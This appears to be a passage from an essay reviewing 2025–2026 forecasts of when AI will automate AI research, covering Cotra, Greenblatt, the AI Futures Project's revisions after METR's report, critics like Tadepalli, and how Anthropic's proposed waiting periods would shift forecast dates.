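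Stronger unreleased models could also make the March guess less wrong than it looks, because in March she was guessing what AI agents could really do, while in January she was forecasting what METR would report. If the best internal models are three months ahead of public ones, their horizon is about 48 hours at the current pace. They would have to be nearly seven months ahead to reach 100 hours.

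The January result is a modest success. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours covers about five months of progress at the current pace, so a forecaster who just extended the trend had a good chance of landing inside it. The March revision shows how much a single uncertain measurement can move a forecast. Neither number is strong evidence of when AI will automate research, and Cotra left her 10% estimate unchanged even as she raised her estimate of the horizon fourfold.

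### Greenblatt's revisions

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI R&D by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August, after the release of GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and reaching a working month from there takes

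log₂(167 × 60 ÷ 25) ≈ 8.6 doublings,

or about four years at that pace. For AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, which he thought only about 25% likely. Even then, his median for the remaining gap to fully automated research engineering was around two years, and automating the rest of AI R&D might take another three to 18 months.

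Horizons have since doubled about every 110 days, much closer to the pace he thought unlikely than to the one he expected. By March 2026, he had already raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to about 26%, and he gave research parity by then a 30% chance. This nearly returned him to his position at the start of 2025. His median for parity was early 2031, about a year after Cotra's.

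Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's coding models of the same period had all beaten his expectations. He also expected companies to use much more computation for training in 2026. He was most surprised by how well agents did on very large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He estimated their 50% horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years, roughly 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long.

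Greenblatt had tested this himself with a program that coordinates many agents. On two software projects that would take people three to 30 years of work, the agents completed what he judged to be three to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. They managed this by writing their own tests and improving the software until it passed. A bad decision rarely ruined the project, since the tests eventually exposed it.

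Greenblatt got a much less impressive result when he asked the agents to improve a well-optimised piece of AI research. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly by adjusting details. They were bad at finding ideas, choosing among them and deciding how long to spend on each. According to Redwood Research, little of AI R&D consists of tasks that are cheap to check, because experiments are often expensive and interpreting them takes judgement. Greenblatt also thought judgement was improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out long tasks.

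His forecast therefore rose much less than one would expect from a horizon of months or years. This seems right, because his own tests found the largest gains in work that is only a small part of research.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year if the probability peaks and then falls slowly over many years.

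The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A commenter on the update observed that the new dates lay between the project's original ones and those of late 2025. Both forecasters now thought that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year at 80% success, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is a judgement about what a horizon means in practice, which can't be determined from METR's chart.

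The project also checks its scenario against events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI take off over the course of 2027, between 21 and 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 to 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between December 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

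The 65% average came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, but a critic quoted in a discussion at Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the project's own estimate, the speedup AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the predicted level. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but it still does not measure the research speedup.

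By August, the project had a method that used the speedup directly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assumed that the part of the coding speedup above 1 grows exponentially. If the speedup is now U, doubles its excess over 1 every D months, and must reach V for an Automated Coder, then

months remaining = D × log₂((V − 1) ÷ (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required speedup of 20. This gives log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings and a date of about May 2028. If the speedup in August was only 1.2, the date becomes May 2029. If the doubling time was 3.6 months, it becomes the end of 2027. The method is better than guessing what a three-year horizon would mean, but its main evidence is surveys in which Anthropic's staff rated their own speed, so the date will be too early if they now exaggerate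 more than they used to.

The August dates were only slightly earlier than the previous ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They also put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. By their calculation, the speedup from AI at Anthropic was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February it had been further behind the scenario than anything else they compared.

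They reached the new dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, using only runs that match METR's current estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research judgement, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its R&D is automated | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

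The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's report was the biggest influence on the update as a whole and most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data. The February date needs the most caution. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, so keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate leaves a small, unusual set with aggressive assumptions. If the model was wrong for some other reason, those runs may match the present but predict the future poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusions. Their forecast also moved later when they required the model to match a much smaller acceleration in May.

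Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the change was in the right direction but too large. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that much of the movement in November came from people accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

These forecasters also influence one another. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling behind her November post, and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Kokotajlo based his August doubling time partly on Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. When all four move their dates in the same direction within a week, their changes are closer to a single judgement of METR's report than to four independent ones.

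### Forecasts of slower automation

Older surveys gave far later dates. A discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes a median of 2116 among AI experts for the automation of all human jobs and, for artificial general intelligence, 2081 among forecasters with strong track records. Neither date is a forecast for the automation of AI research. All human jobs include nursing and plumbing, so someone could accept the 2116 date and still expect AI to take over AI R&D this decade. The surveys also predate the 2026 evidence.

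The same discussion includes a reason to distrust short timelines, at least from company executives. Elon Musk predicted almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous cars were about a year away. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted something like general intelligence within two to three years, and gave the same estimate about 20 months later. This is a fair objection to relying on executives, and the AI Futures Project gives only a little weight to predictions by their companies' researchers. The objection applies less to forecasts based on METR's measurements, which anyone can check against later results.

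Even the people who worked on *AI 2027* disagreed. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters did. Six months later, it cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in support. Asked what was holding coding agents back, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so this objection is now weaker for well-specified programming, but it still applies to the failures in judgement that Greenblatt and METR found in 2026.

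A more basic disagreement is whether good coding agents will become good researchers. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* identifies this progression as a key assumption of *AI 2027*, in which coding agents gradually come to understand experiments better. If they do not, AI could write nearly all of a company's code while people still decide what to test.

The most detailed reply to the November forecasts came from Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people changed their minds too quickly. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, which many people with long timelines already accept may come soon. They doubt the next step, from an AI that can do AI research to one that outperforms experts in every field, because it may require data that only slow work in those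 fields can provide. METR's findings don't address that step. This is a strong argument against a date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but it doesn't affect the 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

His other arguments do apply to that date. He repeats his objection that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. He adds that in Greenblatt's model, doubling that computing power relative to trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

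He also considers the reported labour speedups implausible. His figures fit a rule in which a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as multiplying the number of researchers by 49. A company with that speedup should be willing to lose

1 − 1/7² ≈ 98%

of its researchers before giving up its AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to this. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that is a speedup of √(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 1.3.

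The two numbers are not quite comparable. The OpenAI question measures how much its researchers gained over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, not over having no AI. OpenAI may also be getting less from its models than Anthropic is. And people may find it as hard to judge how many colleagues their AI is worth as how much faster it makes them. Still, these differences don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 1.3 and the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. Tadepalli thinks the true speedup is above 1.3, but not by much.

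Finally, Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models caught up with the leaders in public tests in the autumn. If AI-assisted research were already the main source of progress, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He grants that DeepMind may still be behind internally. DeepMind could also have caught up by spending more on computing power, so its progress is only moderate evidence against a large AI speedup.

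These objections justify a later date than February 2027 and a wider range than the AI Futures Project gives. They give much less support to the decades-long timelines of the older surveys. Even if AI accounts for only half of Anthropic's acceleration, the company's models are improving quickly, and a forecaster who expects automation in the 2040s has to explain what will stop them.

### The effect of deliberate delay

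The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that companies go as fast as they technically can, and Greenblatt mostly leaves aggressive government action out of his. A deliberate slowdown could therefore make their dates wrong even if they have judged the technology correctly.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the project's model. Research continues during the pause, so the company has better methods when training starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

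Keeping new models out of research has a larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

| Measure | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

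These are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that companies apply the wait to every improved model from early 2027. The later milestone moves further because each model helps build the next, so the delays accumulate.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and got a similar result for superintelligence, with a 14-day wait adding 37 days. The delay is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but the 60-day wait would add only about a third of a year.
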